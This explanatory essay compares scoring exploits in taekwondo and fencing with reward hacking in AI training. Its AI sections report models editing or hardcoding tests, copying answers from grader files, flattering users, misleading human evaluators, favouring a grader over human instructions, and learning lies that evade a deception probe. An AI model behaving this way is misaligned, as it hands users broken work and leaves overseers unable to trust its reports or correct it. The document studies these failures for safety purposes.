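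Comparing different brands of vest under the same rules would separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the rules. Márquez, López-Gullón and colleagues (2022) did this with elite fighters in *Comparison between the KPNP and Daedo Protection Scoring Systems* (KPNP is another spelling of KP&P), and Almeida and colleagues cite the work as evidence that fighters adapt to each brand's sensors. Scoring records from 23 events in 2025 also suggest that the brand matters. MASTKD's *2025 WT Scoring Records Across PSS Systems Showed DAEDO Led Output* (2025) reports that Daedo's system registered the most kicks to both the body and the head, while events with the other two systems relied more on coaches' protests. But differences in the number of rounds or the strength of the fighters could produce the same ranking.

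### Extra sensors at the 2010 Asian Games

A fighter who uses a monkey kick exploits the way the system scores contact without altering the equipment. Tampering, by contrast, means altering the detector or what it receives, so that the score no longer reflects even the contact the detector was built to measure.

The best-known allegation of tampering concerns Yang Shu-chun of Taiwan. AFP's *Taiwan taekwondo fighter disqualified over 'sensor' socks* (2010) reported that an official at the Asian Games found an extra sensor taped to each of her heels at her quarter-final. The authorised socks already had sensors built in. The federation disqualified her, and its secretary general, Yang Jin-suk, said the extra sensors could help her score more easily and called this unfair manipulation of equipment. Yang Shu-chun and her coach occupied the contest area in protest and were reprimanded for it.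 She denied cheating, and Taiwanese officials said inspectors had passed her equipment before the bout.

The two sides disagreed about how the sensors got there and whether she meant to gain from them, so the case is weak evidence of how fighters respond to electronic scoring, though it is often described as cheating the machine. It does show that a scoring system that depends on what competitors wear needs inspectors as well as sensors.

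Under the current rules published by the Government of Ontario, a fighter who kicks the vest with the side or bottom of the foot in a clinch gives the opponent one point, while one who tries to manipulate the sensitivity of a sensor is disqualified. The harsher penalty for tampering makes sense because tampering can make every later reading worthless, whereas a clinch kick affects one score and is easy for a referee to see.

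### New rules and what followed

In Korean competitions, judges warn a fighter who uses the monkey kick and deduct the points that the vest registers for it. Moenig notes that in international matches in the 2010s, nobody could overrule the vest's score. The federation had adopted electronic scoring because it did not trust its judges, so it was reluctant to let them correct the scores.

The federation chose to penalise movements that the new style relied on. In October 2016, thirty coaches met in Korea and named the overuse of the front leg and the shortcomings of the electronic system as the sport's central problems. The federation then began penalising athletes for lifting a leg to block and for keeping it in the air for more than three seconds. It also replaced warnings with full penalty points, each worth a point to the opponent. Moenig predicted that penalties would decide many contests.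 Almeida and colleagues cite research showing that penalty points rose by 35% after 2017, but some of that rise may have occurred only because offences that once earned a warning now counted in full.

In 2017 the federation also doubled the value of an ordinary body kick to two points. Vests score this kick most readily, and the change made it more attractive relative to a three-point head kick. From 2022, matches became a best of three rounds, with the score reset each round, so a fighter could no longer build an early lead and protect it for the rest of the match. Almeida and colleagues credit this change with a more explosive pace. The basic technique seems to have survived, since Kim and Kang, in *Analysis of Competition Contents Before and After the Revision*, examined 337 matches and found roundhouse and pushing kicks frequent both before and after the change.

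Coaches can appeal for a video review, and they have learned when to do so. According to a study that Almeida and colleagues cite, about 44% of appeals at the 2024 Olympics changed the points, and coaches appealed more often in the last 30 seconds of a round. Appeals succeeded 69% of the time for fighters who were ahead and 42% for those who were behind. Almeida and colleagues suggest that leaders use appeals to secure their advantage. A simpler explanation is that the coach of a fighter who is behind has little to lose by appealing against a call that was probably correct, as with late challenges in baseball.

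Under the 2026 changes, a turning kick to the head earns six points instead of five, and gloves with sensors are meant to revive punching, which had nearly disappeared under electronic scoring. But officials no longer review head kicks on video when fighters wear electronic helmets. If those helmets still respond to a slight touch, this change removes one of the few human checks on the light contact that critics object to most.

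### Changing the sensor instead of the penalties

Fencing had a similar problem, and its international federation responded by changing the detector itself. In electric foil, a hit registers when the tip of the weapon presses against the opponent's jacket. Fencers learned to whip the flexible blade so that the tip flicked onto the back or shoulder for a few milliseconds. In the mid-2000s, the federation raised the minimum contact time to about 15 milliseconds, which made flicks harder to score with but did not eliminate them. The fix worked fairly well because a flick makes briefer contact than an ordinary thrust, and the equipment could already measure contact time.

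People in taekwondo have had similar ideas. Jin Song, who invented an early scoring system, told Scientific American that its pressure sensor wouldn't register even a very hard push, because it responded only to quick impacts. Kim Sei Hyeok, a former coach of the Korean national team, suggested removing the sensors from the soles of the socks so that pushing kicks would stop scoring. Either change would target the cut kick more precisely than a higher force threshold, which would also stop some good kicks from scoring. Neither would do much to stop monkey kicks from scoring, because they use the edge of the foot and can be quick.

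The most ambitious proposal is to have software recognise the technique. In *AI-Driven Real-Time Kick Classification in Olympic Taekwondo Using Sensor Fusion*, Mistri (2025) proposes adding motion sensors to fighters' bodies and feet and training a program to identify each kick from its movement, force and point of contact. Difficult kicks would earn more points, and an accidental bump that matched no known kick would earn none. Mistri says fighters still hold one leg up, slide a foot along the vest to create pressure and tap from the clinch, despite a decade of penalties aimed at this style.

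Mistri relies on a 2024 study that classified kicks with 96–98% accuracy. At that rate, a program would misjudge two to four of an average 2015 finalist's 106 kicks. Similar work has used easier tests. The 2022 helmet study reached 90% accuracy, but only in distinguishing punches from roundhouse kicks against a dummy.

Neither accuracy figure measures how accurately the software would score fighters who had studied it. If a spinning kick earned twice as many points as a plain one, fighters would look for the smallest hip turn that the software counted as a spin. Extra sensors would help only if fooling all of them at once took about as much effort as a real spinning kick. To find out, the federation would have to pay skilled fighters to try to score with bad kicks before using the system in competition.

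## What do AI models learn when a program or another model grades them?

AI models learn whatever raises their score, which usually includes both real skills and ways to exploit the grader's mistakes. Models trained on people's approval learned to flatter. ChatGPT learned to talk about goblins because of an accidental bias in a reward model, and coding models have passed tests without writing working programs. Better graders reduce these exploits, in some experiments to almost nothing, but they still don't reward qualities they weren't set up to check.

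### Training on people's approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from people's ratings of sample outputs. The raters know when an answer convinces them but often cannot tell whether it is right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's outputs. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid evaluators to check outputs from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards.

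The story models invented evidence or quoted it selectively. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them during training by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

The story results are weaker than they look. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and that the reward model received no story. Neither the model nor its grader could work out the right answer, so training could improve little except the persuasiveness of the model's arguments. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from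 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

The critics repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, so missing text was not the whole explanation. Accuracy in that test stayed close to chance, however. The critics accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how often this happens in ordinary training. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the original experiment made honest effort unproductive, so no reward based on the visible argument could have encouraged it.

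A clearer case comes from a product in public use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI also suspected other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data. The blogger Simon Willison quotes its early assessment that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have produced the flattery together.

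*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's standard tests missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it after users in a trial rated it well. User approval therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. If a second check has the same weakness as the first, it is unlikely to reveal that a model is exploiting that weakness.

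### Reward models and the point where more training hurts

A reward model measures how closely an output resembles outputs that people preferred. It doesn't capture anything its examples left unclear, and its predictions become less reliable as outputs differ more from those examples.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a reward model remains a useful guide to quality. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of outputs. They then used the smaller models to select better outputs or train a language model to produce them, and scored the results with the large model.

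The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n selects harder, and the selected answers become less like the model's typical ones. The researchers measured this change by the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two models produce the same outputs with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality over the starting model followed

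true quality = d(a − bd)

The constant a is how quickly selection helps at first, and b is how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the benefit. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1:

| Distance from the starting model, d | Gain in true quality |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = 5, and the entire gain is lost by d = 10. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would think quality was steadily improving.

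With these values, reaching the peak by sampling would take about 200 billion answers to each question, which is impractical. A poorer reward model has a larger b. At b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers, and the best possible gain is 1 instead of 2.5.

Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(a − b ln d), where the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance where it peaks, instead of twice. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

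Quality fell, so either the noise in the reward model's scores had an unusual distribution or the model's errors were partly systematic. If the errors were simple random noise, as variable as true quality, an answer that scored 2 points above average would be 1 point better on average. With harder selection, quality would rise only half as much as the score, but it would keep rising. Systematic errors are more like a machine's blind spot than a judge's random missed fouls.

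Larger reward models and more rating data both delayed the decline. Making the trained model larger did not make it start sooner, which is somewhat surprising if one expects more capable models to find more exploits. A KL penalty, which grows as a model moves away from its starting point during training, worked much like stopping early. It limited the damage but did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting point.

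The same pattern appears in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with another model's verdicts standing in for true quality. The decline therefore doesn't depend on having a separate grader to exploit. Correcting for the known tendency to reward long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

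Gao and colleagues' curve describes total quality but does not predict which habit a model will pick up, such as ChatGPT's talk of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward model for the "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to those that mentioned the creatures.

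The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The training reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training without them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress goblin mentions.

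No quality test had flagged the habit. Employees and users noticed it because goblins are funny. If a reward model had an equally strong preference for slightly overconfident advice, for example, people might take much longer to notice.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

A test program runs a piece of code and checks whether it gives the expected results. Persuasion can't change the grade, and the same code gets the same grade every time. The program doesn't check cases that nobody wrote a test for, and it usually doesn't check how the code reached its answer. Researchers have measured exploitation of test programs in several ways, and their figures differ enormously.

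In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. They told the models to follow the instructions and stop if the tests were flawed, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of altered bug-fixing tasks in large codebases but 2.9% of a set of single-function puzzles.

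Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, returned a value that counted as equal to anything it was compared with, or gave a different answer the second time it was called. Claude models mostly edited tests, while OpenAI models used a wider range of methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped more with Claude Opus 4.1 than with models that used other methods.

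These tasks force a choice between cheating and failing, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks that models could complete either honestly or by a shortcut. In one, the agent had to search a large log for certain records. The honest method took about eight steps, but OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps.

Exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-V3, which exploited shortcuts only 0.6% of the time. After that initial training, developers trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone and V3 mainly on examples of good answers. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to look for shortcuts, although the two training processes also differed in other ways.

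The sample sizes imply about 275 scored attempts per model, or roughly 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. The breakdown by type of task is less believable. V3 made about 70 attempts at each type, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%, but Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in all four types.

More recent agents took shortcuts far more often in tests where researchers had planted the shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on machine-learning tasks with known loopholes and judged that 57.1% of runs exploited one. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The tasks were artificial and covered only three kinds of loophole, so the figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

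Exploitation is harder to define when the agent has just done a poor job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 systems, from a small data reader to an operating system core. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a complete system should pass both sets.

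Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with project size. Among the worst tenth of results, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately and could not share information.

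Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they also found that deliberate exploits were rare. An agent that tried to connect the features and failed would produce the same gap. Either way, the user is misled, because a nearly perfect test report hides a broken system, but the gap is much weaker evidence of what agents are trying to do.

In one clear exploit, an agent asked to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program controlling the run kept the table because it had the higher visible score. Selection alone can therefore favour an exploit, even without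 further training of the model.

### Asking a model not to cheat

Telling a model not to cheat is cheap, and it sometimes has little effect. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models:

| What the researchers added to the task | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to the kind of solution the task was meant to have | 95% |
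| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A plea that shortcuts would hold up Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests that each wording was tried only a few times, so the differences between wordings may be due to chance. But no wording came close to stopping the behaviour. A year later, *BAITBENCH* similarly found that prompts about producing valid results cut exploitation by only 6.2 percentage points.

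Zhong and colleagues got a very different result on their simple puzzles with contradictory tests, where GPT-5 cheated on 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest. All the prompts forbade changing the tests, but the strictest also told the model to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, which gave it an acceptable alternative to passing. On the harder bug-fixing tasks, a similar option to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

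Giving an agent an acceptable way to give up may therefore work better than forbidding it to cheat, at least when the task cannot be done honestly. When the task can be done honestly but is tedious, as in Thaman's log search, giving up is less attractive to an agent that has learned to finish tasks.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

The findings are split, partly because the studies count different things.

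| Study | What it counts | Do more capable models do it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally yes, but newer Claude models did it less than an older one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones | No, they do it less |
| A report by the coding company Cursor, which Rogero cites | Finding a known solution instead of working it out | Generally yes, except among GPT models |
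| Thaman | Taking a shortcut when an honest solution exists | No clear pattern |

The gap Zhao and colleagues report shrinks as models become more capable, because a capable programmer connects the parts of a database properly. But the rate at which models pass Zhong and colleagues' impossible tests can rise with capability, since passing them takes ingenuity. Neither result shows how a model's willingness to cheat changes as it becomes more capable.

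Thaman's results suggest that training can matter more than ability to whether a model takes shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never took a shortcut, while o3 completed 87.9% and took shortcuts 11.8% of the time. But when Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The rise for Opus 4.5 could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every model.

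Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The two results are compatible if models compare the effort of cheating with the effort of honest work. Honest work never succeeds on an impossible task, so making the task easier only makes the cheat easier to find. In Thaman's harder tasks, honest work takes more effort but cheating doesn't.

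Newer models still reward hack at high rates. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. In June 2026, Cursor's auditing model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on a standard coding benchmark came from retrieving a known answer. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had run on its main set of software tasks, and it did not consider the results a sound measure of the model's abilities.

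### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade or flag another model's output. Developers use such judges for work that no test program can check, such as medical advice, and often give them a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the judge thinks an answer meets the first and third, the answer earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. The rubric leaves out whatever its author didn't think to list, and the judge may misapply the listed criteria.

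An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one known bias at a time. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the following score:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score came from a normal judge with a rubric. The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a specific layout. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step when the training score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

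| Feature the judge favoured | Start in instruction-following training | Start in health training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | Did not occur | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Specific layout | Step 301 | Did not occur |

Models learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. The ratio was close to 1 for particular words and blessings in the runs that exploited them, and about 0.55 for self-praise. Training on the real task at first discouraged self-praise, so the model took longer to learn that it earned a bonus. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just six cases, but it held when the researchers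 changed the size of the bonus.

Exploits that were harder for the model to produce spread more slowly after it discovered them. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time, and the layout exploit spread the most slowly. Taekwondo is loosely similar, since an easy trick should spread through the sport faster than one that takes years of practice.

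The models that learned exploits gained less real ability from training, and one lost ability. On a separate health test, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without the added bias scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, worse than before training. The models that learned to use blessings or favoured words improved slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4.

Real judges also make exploitable mistakes that nobody added. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. At regular checkpoints, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

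With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria, a figure that isn't directly comparable because the later ones count only credited criteria. Still, the rise during training shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model trained on its grades.

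The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug and its maximum dose, a lenient judge may accept the drug alone. Judges also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted related statements in place of the required one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, with a similar mix of types.

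The model trained with the weak judge improved on an independent health test until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, roughly as Gao and colleagues' curve predicts. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Larger trained models exploited the weak judge about as much as smaller ones did, which is also consistent with Gao and colleagues' results.

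LLM judges also miss cheating that has a plausible justification. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to detect cheating on their impossible tasks. They caught 86–89% of the cheating on the simple puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug-fixing tasks. In one missed case, the cheating model justified its change as preserving compatibility with older software, and the judge accepted this.

### What changes when the grader changes

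Changing only the grader can determine whether a model learns to cheat. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared three graders for mathematical answers: a set of fixed rules, a small language model, and the same small model after extra training as a grader. After about 450 rounds, the specially trained grader's scores rose well above those of a stronger model used as a check, while the other two graders' scores stayed close to the stronger model's. The extra training had apparently given the small model a new weakness, so developers cannot assume that a specialised grader is safer.

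Restricting access to the grader also reduces cheating. Thaman protected the grading files, checked intermediate steps and limited what agents could read, and the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in the share of tasks completed. Zhong and colleagues reduced successful cheating to nearly zero by hiding the tests, but models then did worse on ordinary tasks, because tests also help with legitimate programming.

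When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Extra tests seem to help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, and to do little for one that finds the work too hard.

A more accurate judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after it was trained with their stronger judge. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges asked only which answer was better preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubrics' points rewarded mentioning something, so the model mentioned more. Economists who study employment call this the multitask problem, in which workers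 rewarded for some parts of a job neglect the others.

Training may also teach a model to try to satisfy the grader itself. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gave o3 different beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Such a model would presumably behave well under a good grader and adapt quickly to a bad one.

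## Does penalising detected cheating make a model honest or only harder to catch?

Penalising detected cheating can make a model more honest, harder to catch, or sometimes both. In experiments with small language models, penalties based on a perfect detector almost eliminated cheating, as did penalties based on a few imperfect detectors. Other imperfect detectors, including some that looked accurate before training, produced models that cheated or lied most of the time and usually went undetected. A high catch rate helped, but the result also depended heavily on whether the detector's mistakes followed a pattern and how freely the model could search for that pattern.

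### Lies checked by a probe

Cundy and Gleave, whose payoffs illustrated Becker's condition earlier, tested this question using lying as the form of cheating. They built a dataset of about 65,000 scenarios, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one scenario, the model is the assistant in an entertainment app, and its records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts what the model has been told, so the researchers always knew which reply was the lie.

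The detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers trained the probe on 5% of the scenarios and used it to help label the rest. The set-up imitates a company that wants to save money on human raters. It assumes ordinary raters prefer a lie they don't notice to an awkward truth. Experts recognise and reject the lie, but they are expensive, so they check only the replies the probe flags. A lie the probe missed was therefore worth +2, a truthful reply +1 and a lie it caught −1.

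The researchers used these values to simulate choices between the two replies in each pair, without human raters. A missed lie beat the truth 73% of the time. Their formula implies that a caught lie wins 12% of the time, although they report 5%.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in two ways. Trial-and-error training was reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on the simulated choices scored eight of the language model's replies to each prompt. The second method, direct preference optimisation, trained the model on the fixed pairs, so it never tried out replies of its own. Three of the resulting models show the range of outcomes:

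| Training method | Probe's catch rate | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trial and error | 57% | 93% |
| Trial and error | 95% | 8% |
| Fixed examples | 82% | 15% |

Under trial-and-error training, models lied more than 85% of the time once the catch rate fell below about 75%, and the probe used in training missed nearly all of their lies. The change was abrupt, but the exact threshold is uncertain because Cundy and Gleave also put it at about 70% and, in an appendix, at about 60%. Models that learned from fixed examples lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates, and they lied gradually more often as the probe got worse.

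A rate just under 25% is a weak result, since the original Llama model already lied in 22% of cases. In most of those cases, outsiders had forced the assistant to lie or the lie was trivial. The lowest rates are also imprecise, because GPT-4o classified which replies were lies and agreed with human graders 91% of the time.

### Why catching most lies was not enough

Becker's condition implies that, with these values, a lie is worth more than the truth on average only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. The model learned to lie even at a catch rate of 57%, where the average lie is worth 2 − 3 × 0.57, or 0.29, and the truth is worth 1.

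The 57% applies to the lies in the dataset. During training, a model's lies soon stop being representative of that dataset, because training discourages lies that get caught and encourages lies that don't. Suppose the model's eight replies to a prompt are four truths, three caught lies and one missed lie, and that the reward model scores them perfectly. The average score is 0.375. Once the caught lies have disappeared, leaving seven truths and one missed lie, the average is 1.125.

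| Reply | Score | Compared with the early average | Compared with the later average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truth | 1 | +0.625 | −0.125 |
| Caught lie | −1 | −1.375 | None left |
| Missed lie | 2 | +1.625 | +0.875 |

Training favours replies that beat the average, so at first it strengthens both the truthful replies and the undetected lie, and lying becomes rarer overall. Once the caught lies are gone, a truthful reply is below average and training weakens it. The catch rate for the remaining lies is close to zero, far below one third, so the model is now like the informed agent facing the repeatable machine.

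By this argument even a tiny gap should eventually be enough, so it is less obvious why a 95% catch rate worked. Part of the answer is that the probe only labelled the training data. The reward model scored the model's own replies, and it had to learn from examples which lies the probe would miss. With 58,500 pairs, a 57% catch rate leaves about 25,000 examples of missed lies, while a 95% rate leaves about 2,900. In one version of the experiment, the reward model recognised about 70% of missed lies when the probe's catch rate was around 60%, but only 35% when it was 88%. When the reward model can't distinguish a missed lie from a caught one, it gives both a low score.

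The honest models were therefore honest partly because the reward model learned the probe's mistakes poorly. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact values instead of the simulated choices, the probe had to catch about 75% of lies, rather than 60%, before the language model became mostly honest. They expect larger models to learn the probe's mistakes from fewer examples. But probes were more accurate on larger models, and the experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

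A company trying to save money could easily choose too low a catch rate. The probe caught roughly 70% of lies at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and roughly 90% at 1%. Catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful replies. Each false alarm takes an expert's time, which makes the 70% setting attractive, but that setting is close to the point where trial-and-error training starts to produce models that lie.

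Penalising every flagged reply without review would save the experts' time, avoiding 48,600 reviews in a typical version of the experiment. The early results were similar for catch rates up to 90%, but lying seemed to increase again above that, where the probe was also penalising many truthful replies. The theory predicts that false alarms would have this effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest another cause, that penalised truthful replies reveal more about how the probe works. Only one model at a 95% catch rate lied much more than the others, so there may be little increase to explain.

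The model trained against the 57% probe mostly produced lies that scored just low enough to pass. Many still scored well above truthful replies, so a stricter cut-off would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some detectors out of training so that developers can use them to check whether the model has adapted to the others.

### How a KL penalty kept some models honest

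The KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, made a large difference. Training maximised

reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible balance, it multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(D/β), where D is the difference between their rewards. A smaller β therefore increases the effect of any given reward difference, and it does so exponentially.

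Suppose the reference model tells one lie that the probe would miss for every 100 truthful replies. The reward model only partly recognises such lies, so it scores them 0.3 higher than the truth instead of a full point higher. Leaving aside the lies that get caught, the trained model would behave as follows:

| β | Factor by which the odds of a missed lie grow | Share of replies that are missed lies |
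|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4% |

These numbers are invented, but the experiment showed a similar pattern. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of replies were undetected lies when β was below 0.05 (the default was 0.1), and lying fell towards zero as β rose. Replies also became repetitive at the lowest values of β. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less, presumably because the reward model rarely scored a lie above the truth, which left little incentive to lie for the penalty to counteract.

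The penalty for diverging from the reference model promotes honesty only if that model is mostly honest. It also limits useful learning. Cundy and Gleave note that developers training models to reason use ever smaller values of β, the penalty's weight, which makes it doubtful that the largest models will get this protection.

Training on fixed examples needed no such restraint. It used one truth and one lie per scenario, and never showed the model how a slightly different lie would have scored. The model seems mainly to have learned how often raters preferred lies overall. With an 82% catch rate, the simulated raters would choose the lie in 17% to 23% of pairs, depending on which figure for caught lies is right, and the trained model lied 15% of the time. But training on fixed examples usually produces less capable models than trial and error, so developers may be reluctant to give up the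 riskier method.

The experiment gave undetected lies the highest reward by design and did not measure whether replies were otherwise useful. A developer would also want to know whether a penalty stops a model from learning the task it is being trained for.

### Penalise the cheat or discard it?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a December 2025 coding experiment accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR for 2026, measured both cheating and skill. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles and, without telling it, left a loophole that let it replace the tests meant to check its code. Before training, the model tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of answers. In every run, it discovered the loophole within about 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it cheated on 79% of new puzzles. On another 14%, it wrote a correct solution and replaced the tests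 anyway. A model trained on the same puzzles without the loophole hardly ever cheated.

The researchers compared two ways of using a detector. A penalty subtracts points from a flagged answer, so training pushes the model away from it. Screening discards the flagged answer, so it has no direct influence on training. They ran each combination of detector and method three times.

With a perfect detector, the penalty kept cheating at about 0%. Screening, which discards detected cheats, left it at 0.9% and slowly rising. Discarding a cheat stops training from rewarding it but doesn't discourage it. The detector also didn't count an answer as cheating if its code was correct, so answers that both solved the puzzle and replaced the tests stayed in the training data, and replacing tests became more common. The models trained with a perfect detector became better programmers than the one trained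 without a loophole, which surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation.

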